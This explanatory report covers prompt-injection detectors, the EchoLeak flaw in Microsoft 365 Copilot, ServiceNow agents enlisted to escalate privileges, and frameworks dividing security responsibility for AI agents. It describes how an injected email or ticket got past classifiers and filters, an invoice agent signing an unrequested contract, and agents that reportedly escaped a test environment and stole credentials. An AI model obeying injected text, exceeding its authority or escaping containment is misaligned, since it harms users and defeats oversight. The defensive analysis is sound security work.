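A fixed list of attacks contains ones that have already worked on some system. Developers can read the list, and they often train or tune their defences on its examples. Nasr and colleagues point out that many other machine-learning systems remain partly useful when they have learned only familiar cases, but attackers have every reason to look for unfamiliar ones. When a listed attack fails, the test moves on to the next item, whereas a real attacker would learn something about the defence from the failure.

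The narrowness of the older lists is part of the problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared their contest with benchmarks of 100 to 1,000 attacks, usually built from templates. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had let through fewer than 5 percent of attacks on such benchmarks, but it let through 32 percent of the contest's attacks, even though their writers had never targeted it. OpenAI's GPT-5 let through at most 0.2 percent of attacks on earlier agent benchmarks and 22.8 percent in the contest.

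A larger and more varied list would therefore give the retailer a more realistic figure, but the list would still be fixed. SecAlign's failure rate rose to 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively, but they used a different set of tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Adaptive tests are also biased, because they favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filter's verdict and confidence score, and say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. Hackett and colleagues assumed an attacker who could query the detector without limit. Contest participants got feedback on each submission and faced no penalty for failing. A stranger who writes to the retailer's support address would usually get far less feedback.

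The number of attempts is a rough measure of the effort an attacker needs. Teams that eventually got past Prompt Shields in the contest's main phase made an average of 89 submissions first, though the number varied enormously between teams. Getting past a general language model acting as judge took an average of 506. Dozens of odd messages to one mailbox should attract attention if someone at the retailer looks at what the guardrail has blocked. An attacker could avoid that attention by practising elsewhere, since any Azure customer can use Prompt Shields.

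A detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is therefore an upper bound, as Liu cautioned. An adaptive result is closer to what a skilled, patient attacker could do, which matters more as the agent gains access to more valuable resources.

### Keeping the filter as one layer

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are fairly easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In their own tests, Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, but that attack used only one template. Stronger evidence that detectors help comes from the main phase of Microsoft's contest, where the defences detected more than four-fifths of the emails that made the assistant use its mail tool.

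A separate check can also help because a model doing a task may obey an injection that it would recognise as an attack if asked. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web pages, tested fifteen models both as detectors and as agents doing a task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection as an attack in the detection test. This is a reason to inspect the shopper's email before the support agent starts work on it, even if the same model does both.

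Studies disagree about how much a company gains by combining several checks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks kept working against combined guardrails, and they argue that stacking detectors doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that stacking helped more than anything else. In the profit-forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini, the share of teams that succeeded fell from 60 percent against Prompt Shields alone to 17 percent against all the defences together. In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination on that model.

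The two results are compatible because Microsoft's combination mixed different kinds of defence, including one that examined the model's internal activity, and the contestants had a few weeks and no confidence scores. Microsoft had also changed several defences at once for the second phase, so nobody can say which change mattered most. A varied set of checks probably makes successful attacks much harder, though not impossible. It also costs the deployer more, because the language-model judge was far more expensive to run than a text classifier.

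Microsoft doesn't present Prompt Shields as sufficient. Microsoft (2025) calls it a probabilistic defence, which lowers the chance of an attack but can't guarantee to stop it, and says its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". It advises customers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems to contain it, so a retailer that relied on Prompt Shields alone would be going against Microsoft's advice.

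Microsoft distinguishes such defences from deterministic ones, which block a particular attack whatever the model does. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could use images in an assistant's answers to leak data, Microsoft blocked that route instead of trying to recognise every message that might exploit it. Microsoft also treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend, so text that merely evades Prompt Shields doesn't qualify.

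Microsoft asks for the user's approval when it can't detect or block a harmful action reliably enough. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. The retailer could do the same by having the clerk press "send". The clerk, who knows what the enquiry was about, could then catch a reply that is going to an unfamiliar address or contains another shopper's order history. Checking each reply would take a few seconds, and a clerk who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them carefully. The retailer could limit this by letting the agent send routine delivery updates to the address on the order and requiring approval only when a reply goes somewhere else.

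## Two incidents: a flaw the provider repaired and a default left to the customer

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In early 2025 it had a classifier to catch hidden instructions, along with fixed rules to keep data from leaving. A security company got past all of these defenses with a single email. Only Microsoft could repair the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and it did. Later that year another security company reported that AI agents made by ServiceNow, whose software runs many companies' help desks, could enlist one another in an attack. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, so any change was up to the customer. No victims are known in either case.

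### What EchoLeak could expose

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal websites, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email employees, and Copilot may retrieve those emails along with internal documents. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) reports that hidden instructions in such an email could make Copilot pass internal data to the attacker. Ravia leads the research team that found the flaw. The team was then part of the security company Aim Security.

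Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the message or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans mail in the background. But in the more detailed account by Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, the message has no effect until Copilot retrieves it in response to a question.

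The attacker could then take anything in the model's input. Ravia lists the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. Cybersecurity Dive described the potential loss more broadly, as everything Copilot had access to. Ravia's description is more accurate for a single answer, because Copilot fetches only what seems relevant to the question. But the message stayed in the mailbox, so later questions could have exposed more.

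Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in the public vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings assume that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user, and that the loss of confidential data could be severe. Microsoft's rating is higher because it also assumes that the attack could reach beyond Copilot and tamper with some data.

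### Four protections, all run by Microsoft

Ravia describes four protections that the attack defeated:

- a classifier meant to catch indirect prompt injections before they reached the model
- a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers
- a browser rule that let Copilot's page load images only from approved addresses
- Copilot's references to its sources, which could have led the employee to the strange email

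The classifier served the same purpose as the document check in Prompt Shields. It missed the message because the text resembled ordinary instructions for an employee. Similar wording also got past Prompt Shields in Microsoft's contest.

The link filter and the browser rule were fixed rules, and they failed because they were incomplete. The filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link, and the browser rule allowed an address belonging to a Microsoft service that would pass requests on to other sites. An attacker who finds a gap in a fixed rule can exploit it reliably. But once Microsoft knows about the gap, it can close it completely, whereas the next reworded email may still fool the classifier.

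The limits on Copilot made the attacker's job harder. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so the attacker had to find another way to get the data out. The retailer's support agent can send email, so an attacker who hijacked it wouldn't have to defeat a link filter or a browser rule.

Reddy and Gujral think that strictly separating outside messages from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, among other measures, putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. As David C warned, the model might ignore the tags. Excluding outside messages from the input altogether would be more reliable, but Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot would then miss some relevant information.

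Their account of the attack relies heavily on Aim's, so it isn't independent confirmation of how each protection failed. Aim also sold guardrails and had an interest in showing that Microsoft's were inadequate. Microsoft did confirm that the flaw existed and was serious.

### A repair that customers could neither make nor see

Aim's researchers needed about three months to work out how Copilot functioned, according to Goldman, which suggests that ordinary customers could see little of these protections. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and installed the full repair on its own servers that month. It published an advisory on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was unusually long, partly because this type of flaw was new and involving the right teams at Microsoft took time.

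The vulnerability record lists Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service" and gives no version number, because customers have no copy of their own to update. Microsoft told them that "no customer action is required." A repair like this reaches every customer at once, including those that have no security staff or might forget to install an update.

But customers had to wait for Microsoft to fix the flaw, and most didn't know it existed. They couldn't retrain the classifier, extend the link filter or remove an address from the browser rule. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior" could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. That seems to imply that some other configuration was safer, which is hard to reconcile with Ravia's conclusion. Customers had no sure protection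 short of giving up Copilot. An early public warning would have let cautious companies switch it off, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. Aim knew of no victims either, and three days after the advisory the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. But these statements did not come from three separate investigations. Aim could not see other companies' Copilot traffic, and the attack was designed to hide its source from the employee. The finding that nobody exploited EchoLeak therefore rests mainly on Microsoft's statement, which customers could do little to check.

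Customers may not have been able to settle the matter from their own audit logs. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a separate flaw that let users reach files through Copilot without leaving a record in the log. According to the entry, Microsoft fixed that flaw without telling customers, so they didn't know their logs might be incomplete.

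EchoLeak was not an isolated case, as Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws of this type. In May 2026 it published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory with the same title as EchoLeak's. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, from June, also concerns a flaw that could let an attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had already repaired the June flaw and said it was publishing the notice only for transparency, so customers had nothing to do when it appeared.

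### The settings customers controlled

Customers could still limit what an attacker would find by restricting which files employees could open. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) points out that Copilot can open whatever the signed-in employee can open, so an attack on an executive could do far more damage than one on a junior clerk. If a company had left its payroll folder open to all staff, an attack on any employee could expose it.

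Microsoft later added two more relevant settings. Both are part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of policies that restrict what people and programs can do with sensitive material.

| Customer's setting | What it keeps from Copilot | Available before the EchoLeak repair? |
|---|---|---|
| File and site permissions | Whatever the employee can't open | Yes |
| DLP policy on labelled email | Email with confidentiality labels the company chooses | No, preview began in June 2025 |
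| DLP policy on outside email | Email from senders outside the company | No, preview began in June 2026 |

Microsoft (2025) announced the policy on labelled email six days before it published the EchoLeak advisory. This policy limits what an attacker can steal, whereas the one on outside email would have kept EchoLeak's message from reaching the model. Microsoft had planned a similar control much earlier. Ferreira's *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* reproduces a product roadmap entry, created in April 2025, in which Microsoft promised administrators control over which emails Copilot could summarise, with a release date of June 2025.

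A year later Microsoft was presenting such a control as a new feature. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the control is off by default, and in November 2026 Microsoft postponed its general release from January to June 2027.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the preview with a message from Google. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The block also applies to old mail, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question. It treats mail as external unless the company has registered the sender's domain as its own, even when the sender works for a sister company. Companies that find the block too broad can apply it only to likely targets, such as executives.

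The retailer couldn't use a block like this on its support agent, because the agent's job is to read email from strangers. It could use one on an AI assistant for the finance director, who has more valuable files and less need for a summary of every sales email.

These settings work only if Microsoft enforces them. In January 2026 customers reported that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails that their policies should have blocked. Because of an error, Microsoft's code ignored the labels on items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February and was distributing a fix a week later. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) also reports that Microsoft confirmed the bug.

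Those customers had done their share of the work and still lost the protection. Unlike EchoLeak, this failure was one they could notice themselves. Office 365 for IT Pros checked the repaired policy by sending a confidential message about an invented project and then asking Copilot about the project. Any company can run a similar test, which should include the Sent Items folder.

### Now Assist agents that enlist one another

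ServiceNow's customers had settings that could have stopped the attack, but they may not have known those settings mattered. Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, includes agents that can categorise help-desk tickets, update records and send email. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found that an attacker could use a harmless agent to reach a powerful one. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

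The attack used a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that can't finish a task find another that can. According to AppOmni, three defaults made this possible. Both language models that customers could choose supported discovery. ServiceNow put agents in the same team when a customer deployed them to the same place, and it made each agent discoverable when the customer published it.

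In one test, Costello used an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent called a second agent that could edit records, and the account obtained the contents of a ticket that ServiceNow's access rules barred it from reading. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed data out of the system.

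The access rules still stopped the user from opening the forbidden ticket directly. But by default the agents worked with the privileges of whoever had started them, here the administrator, regardless of who had written the text they were reading. David C had advised limiting an agent to the privileges of whoever wrote the message.

The retailer could run into the same problem if it added a second agent to issue refunds and let its mail agent ask that agent for help. Even if the mail agent itself could only read messages and look up orders, a shopper's message could then lead it to have the refund agent issue a refund.

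Costello's attacks worked only when the agents could use their tools without human approval, so the discovery defaults alone weren't enough to make the attacks possible. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and separating agents into teams by task. Separate teams would limit what a hijacked agent could get others to do, though they wouldn't stop an injection.

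### What "protection enabled" meant

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test, according to AppOmni. It may only have been logging attacks, so the test doesn't necessarily show that the detector failed to recognise one. ServiceNow's guardrail, Now Assist Guardian, could log suspected injections with or without blocking them. The July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes blocking as optional. Snyder, answering customers' questions on ServiceNow's website, described the monitoring as "enabled for logging by default".

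AppOmni doesn't say which mode Costello used. If Guardian was only logging, it may have detected the malicious ticket without stopping the agents. The test is good evidence that the attack can succeed when a customer has the protection on, but it doesn't measure Guardian's detection rate.

ServiceNow had a reason to start with logging. *Now Assist Guardian* advises customers to review the logs for a while before they enable blocking, so that they know how often blocking would interrupt people. Foundry's annotate setting has the same purpose. But with logging alone, an agent may already have copied the record by the time somebody reads the log.

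By March 2026 the default had apparently changed. The instructions ServiceNow updated that month give "block and log" as the default action, except for Platform skills and skills that customers build themselves, which customers have to configure. However, in July 2026 ServiceNow's overview of Guardian still described blocking as something the customer adds, so customers should check the setting on their own system.

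Under the March instructions, ServiceNow also handles conflicting settings better than Foundry does. If a company sets one level of protection for the whole system and another for a single skill, ServiceNow applies the stricter one, whereas in Foundry a weaker guardrail can replace a stronger one.

Blocking might not have completely stopped Costello's attack either. ServiceNow describes blocking as replacing the AI's response with an error message. That protects the person who would have read the response, but it is unclear from that description whether blocking also stops an agent from changing a record before the response appears.

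### "Works as intended"

Costello reported the findings to ServiceNow, whose security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended, according to AppOmni. ServiceNow then revised its documentation. The Hacker News also reports that the company considered the behaviour intended, and adds that the new documentation explained the risks more clearly. Neither AppOmni nor The Hacker News mentions a change to the software. The later switch to blocking changed a default, but ServiceNow's instructions don't connect it with AppOmni's report.

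AppOmni also discovered CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in the same family of products, and ServiceNow issued patches for it, according to CyberScoop. Customers who ran their own copies had to install the update, but ServiceNow had accepted that the fault was in its software. By contrast, when ServiceNow called agent discovery intended, it left customers to work out whether they had a problem and what to change.

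Costello's tests did real damage, but only on a test system. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, classes the work as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so its warning that careless customers are "likely already at risk" is partly a sales pitch. But customers can look up the three defaults themselves.

### Who should answer for a default

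ServiceNow has a reasonable case for leaving these settings to customers. It can't know which of a company's agents should work together. Customers may want their agents to cooperate, and they can restrict that cooperation. The usual division of responsibility for software as a service also makes these settings the customer's job. OpenAI similarly advises companies to consider where any agent runs and what it can access before they deploy it.

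This argument holds only if customers know they have a choice. AppOmni found that users often don't realise that agents are grouped automatically, and that most administrators don't know about the components that connect them. A company could publish two agents, each with sensible permissions, without deciding that one may call the other. ServiceNow's revision of its documentation suggests that the earlier version hadn't explained the risk well enough, so it is hard to hold customers responsible if they deployed agents before the revision.

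The provider is also better placed to prevent the mistake, because it chooses the default for every customer and knows how its settings interact. If discovery were off by default, a company that wanted its agents to cooperate would have to turn it on, and ServiceNow could explain the risk then. Some customers would complain that their agents didn't work together, but that problem is visible and easy to fix. A customer who doesn't realize that its agents are discoverable may not find out until data has gone missing.

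This is not a reason for providers to ship every feature switched off. Customers would soon learn to turn everything on without reading the warnings, and the provider could then blame them for the result. Some strict defaults would also make a product far less useful. Copilot would be nearly useless to a sales team if it ignored outside email unless an administrator intervened, so Microsoft has a good reason to leave that block off by default.

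A provider should be responsible for a default when a safer one would cause most customers little trouble and the danger is hard for them to see. The discovery settings meet both conditions, at least for customers who deployed agents before ServiceNow clarified its documentation. A customer who has read a clear warning and keeps the setting because it is useful shares responsibility. Contracts and law separately determine who pays for a loss.

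New settings can also shift responsibility to customers without anyone saying so. During EchoLeak, administrators had no way to keep outside email away from Copilot, so nobody could reasonably blame a customer for letting it in. Once Microsoft's block is in general release, Microsoft could describe a similar theft as partly the result of a customer's choice. That would be fair if the company had considered the block and rejected it, but less fair if its administrator had missed a notice about an optional feature.

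ServiceNow now tells customers they need controls on who can invoke an agent and what it can access while running. Its *Agentic AI security and governance* also describes role masking, which restricts an agent's privileges while it uses a tool. With a control like that, the administrator's agent in Costello's test could have processed the ticket without the administrator's full access, but the customer would still have to choose which privileges to remove.

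## The Cloud Security Alliance's division of duties for agents, and its rivals

The argument over ServiceNow's defaults began only after AppOmni had built an attack on them. Several organisations are trying to settle such arguments in advance by writing down who does what when a company runs an agent on someone else's platform. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud computing, has produced one of the most detailed schemes. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has a rival scheme, and the large providers publish their own advice. Most expect the deployer to be responsible for what its agent does, but they disagree about who is responsible for a guardrail.

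### Five roles instead of two

The original cloud model had two parties, a provider and a customer, but an agent often involves more. If the retailer builds its support agent on Amazon Bedrock with one of Anthropic's Claude models, Amazon runs the servers and the platform, Anthropic trains the model, and the retailer writes the application. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) distinguishes five roles:

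- The cloud service provider runs the infrastructure underneath the AI system.
- The model provider develops, trains and distributes the model.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's systems and governs their use. Foundry Agent Service and AWS's AgentCore fit this description.
- The application provider builds the product that people use.
- The AI customer uses AI services or applications in its own organisation.

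One company can hold several roles. Amazon would be the cloud service provider and the orchestrated service provider here, and also the model provider if the retailer picked one of Amazon's own models. The retailer would be an application provider because it builds the agent, and an AI customer because its clerks use it. Dividing responsibility among five roles instead of two therefore doesn't reduce the retailer's duties, and may give it two sets of them.

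The matrix is a spreadsheet of control objectives, which are results that security measures should achieve. The 2025 edition had 243 objectives in 18 areas of security, and version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247. For each objective, the spreadsheet lists who owns the control, which part of the system it concerns and what kind of threat it addresses. The Alliance also publishes separate instructions for each role.

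The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* says a customer's audit policy should cover whether its providers' formal statements about their security meet the customer's own requirements. The customer should also evaluate the companies those providers rely on. The retailer is also an application provider, so under the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* it needs a second audit policy for its AI features, its own controls and the protection of its users. Unlike a bank, a mid-sized shop probably doesn't have the staff for this work.

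The Alliance supplies a questionnaire that a company can use to assess itself or a vendor, and a public registry where providers can submit their answers. At the registry's first level, these answers are self-assessments, so the retailer would be reading a provider's own account of its controls. That is still better than a marketing page, because the retailer can test a written answer to a specific question.

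### An owner who cannot pass accountability on

The Cloud Security Alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general. Agents also act on their own, remember things between tasks, use other organisations' tools and hand parts of their work to other agents, called sub-agents. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, released on 22 June 2026, extends the five roles to cover these cases and identifies gaps in responsibility that are specific to agents.

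It does this by setting out who owns the controls at each of ten layers of an agent system. The layers come from a companion paper, *AI Agents: Architecture and Control Plane*, which groups them into three domains. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. The support agent's model would presumably belong to the first domain, its tool calls to the second, and the rules on who may approve a refund to the third.

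Agent 3SRM also defines accountability chains, which are meant to establish who answers for a sub-agent's actions. For example, the retailer's mail agent might ask a refund agent run by another company to return a shopper's money. Each company may have secured its own agent without anyone deciding whether the mail agent should be able to instruct the refund agent. Costello's attacks on ServiceNow's agents exploited a similar gap.

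The Agent Owner is at the end of the chain and bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". For the support agent, this would most naturally be the retailer. It could pay a consultancy to build the agent and AWS to run it, but it would still be accountable for a reply sent to the wrong person. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

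A company can be accountable for an outcome without doing all the work behind it. AWS can be responsible for maintaining a classifier while the retailer is accountable for the email the agent sent after the classifier missed an attack. The rule's main advantage is that a shopper whose address has leaked doesn't have to work out which of four companies made the mistake, but it helps the retailer much less in getting the mistake fixed.

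### CoSAI's one accountable party

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, rather than one owner for everything the agent does. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model.

CoSAI tries the rule on a case close to the retailer's. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal information from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability among four parties:

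- The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart.
- The application developer answers for the guardrails, the checks on input, and the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and responding to the incident.

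This is a sensible way to run an investigation, because investigators list the failed controls and who must repair each one instead of arguing about fault. But a retailer that builds its own agent is responsible for the last two shares, which include most of the controls that could have prevented the leak. The platform provider isn't responsible for the guardrails, even if it sold them.

Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI assigns responsibility for guardrails differently. Its table for "content filtering and moderation" makes the model provider accountable. On Bedrock with Claude, that would be Anthropic, although AWS built the filter and Anthropic can't change it. CoSAI also lists "basic guardrails" among the duties of platform providers like Bedrock. These entries would be consistent if the model provider were responsible for the model's own refusals, the platform provider for the quality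 of its classifier, and the application developer for which text the classifier inspects. CoSAI's tables don't separate those duties, but after an attack the retailer most needs to know whether the classifier was bad or was inspecting the wrong text.

The table shows how the two schemes divide responsibility for the parts of the support agent. The Alliance column applies the Alliance's role definitions, and the CoSAI column draws on CoSAI's tables and lists of duties for services like Bedrock.

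| Part of the support agent | Cloud Security Alliance | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model's resistance to attack | Model provider | Model provider |
| The guardrail's accuracy | Orchestrated service provider | Model provider or platform provider |
| Which text the guardrail inspects | Retailer | Retailer |
| Tool permissions | Retailer | Retailer |
| Memory | Orchestrated service provider stores it, retailer decides what to keep | Retailer |
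| An outside company's tool server | No role clearly fits | Retailer, for the connection to it |
| Logs | Orchestrated service provider records them, retailer reviews them | Platform provider supplies the settings, retailer decides what to keep and monitors use |

The outside tool server is the hardest part to assign to a role. Suppose a mail company runs an MCP server through which the agent reads messages. The company doesn't train models, host the agent or use AI itself, so none of the Alliance's five definitions describes it well. CoSAI has a role for data providers, with duties such as quality checks, but nobody expects a mail company to vouch for the messages strangers send. Microsoft notes in its advice on governing Azure agents that separate data processing terms apply when an agent uses external tools. The retailer ends up with the duty mostly because nobody else has accepted it.

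The shopper's email is nearly as awkward for CoSAI. In another table, CoSAI divides accountability for the different kinds of text that reach a model. On a platform service, the customer is accountable for what users type, and the agent platform is accountable for the prompts that govern tool calls. Accountability for retrieved documents, the category closest to the shopper's email, is "shared". CoSAI therefore makes an exception to its own rule for the text most likely to carry an indirect prompt injection.

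Responsibility for memory and logs is easier to divide, because providing a facility is separate from deciding how to use it. CoSAI wants the application developer to limit the agent's memory to what the task needs. For the retailer, that might mean deleting a shopper's address once the parcel has arrived. CoSAI also wants logs to include each tool call with its parameters, messages between agents, human overrides and attempts to cross a boundary. The organisation then decides whether the law or its own policy requires it to keep them.

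CoSAI's summary matrix is less useful because its labels conflict. For customers who rent only infrastructure, it marks all five layers as both "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as the provider offering no default controls, and "provider-managed", which it defines as the provider owning and operating the layer.

### What changes when the clerk leaves

A division of duties also has to account for changes in how much the agent does alone. According to CoSAI, AWS had not published a responsibility model for AI as of May 2026. Its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead sorts agents into four scopes. Agents in Scope 1 can only read and recommend. In Scope 2, a person must approve every change. In Scope 3, a person starts the task and the agent completes it. In Scope 4, the agent starts tasks itself.

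CoSAI has a similar scale of six levels, L0 to L5, and specifies who is accountable for the agent's behaviour at each. Three versions of the support agent fit these levels roughly as follows.

| Version of the support agent | AWS scope | CoSAI level | Accountable for its behaviour under CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves each reply | 2 | L2 | Application developer |
| The clerk starts the job, and the agent sends the reply | 3 | L3, if staff monitor it | Application developer |
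| An incoming email starts the job | 4 | L4 | Application developer and agent platform |

If the retailer removes the clerk, AWS calls for more sophisticated controls, such as anomaly detection and automatic containment, but doesn't state that any duty moves to AWS. Under Agent 3SRM, the owner is responsible for everything the agent does, with or without a clerk. Under CoSAI's scheme, removing the clerk means that the agent platform's provider shares accountability with the application developer. At L5, where an agent makes decisions across several areas of a business, CoSAI advises organisations to demand contract clauses that hold the platform's provider accountable for outcomes.

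CoSAI's shift conflicts with its rule of one accountable party. It is also hard to see why AWS should answer for the retailer's decision to remove the clerk, since the retailer saves the clerk's wages. A better reason to ask more of the platform provider is that, with nobody approving replies, the platform's monitoring and off switch may be the only protection for shoppers' records if the agent is hijacked. The provider should answer for whether those controls work. At L4 and above, CoSAI wants the off switch proven to work by a test every month or after each deployment.

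A scale of autonomy also leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous. For example, an agent that books meetings and one that issues refunds can both be in Scope 3. Huang (2025) proposed extending AWS's matrix into a "multi-dimensional approach" in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article on the Alliance's website.

OpenAI suggests a more practical measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before someone or something else makes an independent decision. The support agent can finish only a draft if the clerk approves each reply, but without the clerk it can send a shopper's order history to anyone with an email address. OpenAI cautions that approval limits what the agent sends but can't undo its reading of a sensitive record.

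### Microsoft's layers, Google's shared fate and the insider

Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform layer, an application layer and a usage layer. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. At the platform layer, a safety system must filter harmful material from the model's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft builds one into its own services. At the application layer, a second safety system must inspect the content the application adds to the prompt and the application's exchanges with plugins and data connectors. A customer that builds its own application must supply this second system, and Microsoft suggests its Azure AI Content Safety service as one option.

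This division matches Foundry's defaults, which leave the tool checks for the customer to switch on. But an indirect prompt injection crosses the boundary, because it enters through a data connector in the application layer and affects the model, which is in the platform layer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* makes the same point about agents generally, saying that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), a tool with too many permissions, or an exposed environment.

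Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products such as Copilot, because these leave the customer with the least to secure. But customers also have little they can inspect or repair, as the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot showed.

Google Cloud calls its approach shared fate. Under this approach, a provider should define its duties and the customer's, and also help customers do their part with secure defaults and ready-made configurations. Google's own agent products follow this idea unevenly. Agent Gateway blocks unregistered tools by default, but the standard way to apply Model Armor's floor settings on Agent Platform leaves blocking off. Applying shared fate to ServiceNow would make an unsafe default the provider's problem as well as the customer's.

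In October 2026, Abdo, the Microsoft vice president in charge of identity and network access, offered a different comparison. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) told companies to think of agents as insiders, the term security teams use for people with legitimate access who might misuse it, by choice or by mistake.

The comparison to an insider suits a hijacked support agent, because the attacker hasn't broken in or stolen a password, and every action comes from an account the retailer approved. Precautions for insiders make sense here too. Microsoft's *AI security best practices* recommends tracking agents' identities, giving them narrow, short-lived access, and pausing for human approval before high-risk actions such as sending data outside the company. It also refers customers to a separate responsibility model for autonomous agents.

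But calling agents insiders also affects who gets the blame. Employers answer for their staff, and nobody expects the owner of an office building to supervise the tenants' employees. A provider has much more influence over an agent than a landlord has over those employees. It may have trained the model, it maintains the classifier, and an update to either can change the agent's behavior overnight. Abdo's article also announces Microsoft products for containing agents, so its advice helps promote them.

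OpenAI advises companies to treat an agent as an actor within the business but to keep its identity separate from those of employees. If the support agent worked under the clerk's login, the retailer couldn't tell which of them had opened a record.

OpenAI also divides responsibility between provider and customer more precisely than most. When a platform stores an agent's credentials, it must protect them and enforce the access they give, while the customer must limit and check the access it grants. The customer remains responsible for any connector it runs, even if the request comes from an agent on the provider's servers. A retailer that ran its own connector to the mailbox would therefore be responsible, not the platform, if that connector returned every message.

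### When every layer works and the result is wrong

All the schemes that divide a system into layers assume that each layer has an owner and that the boundaries between owners are clear. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, argues that the cloud model worked because both assumptions held, and that they do not hold for agents.

Dave Vellante and Krista Case, analysts at theCUBE Research, developed the objection in *Beyond Shared Responsibility*, which their firm and SiliconANGLE published in September 2026. They argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, whereas agents distribute authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. The chain has five steps: intent, authority, action, consequence and recovery.

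In the retailer's case, the clerk supplies the intent by asking the agent to deal with a message. The retailer supplies the authority through its tool permissions. The platform carries out the action when it passes on the tool call. The consequence might be that a stranger receives a shopper's address. For recovery, somebody has to warn the shopper, find out what else the agent sent and decide when it can resume work.

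Vellante and Case give the example of an agent with a valid identity, approved access to a customer database and permission to send email, which sends sensitive records to the wrong person. In a subtler example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody had asked it to do. An investigator who checked these systems layer by layer could find that every layer had worked as its owner intended, and would have no one to hold accountable.

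Vellante and Case's other example is weaker. In an incident at the AI company Hugging Face that involved more than 17,000 actions, agents trying to pass a test escaped from their environment, exploited vulnerabilities and stole credentials. Vellante and Case first distinguish this incident from authorised access, but later use it to illustrate authorised access. Their first description is more convincing, and it supports the layered model, which assigns duties such as isolation and credential protection.

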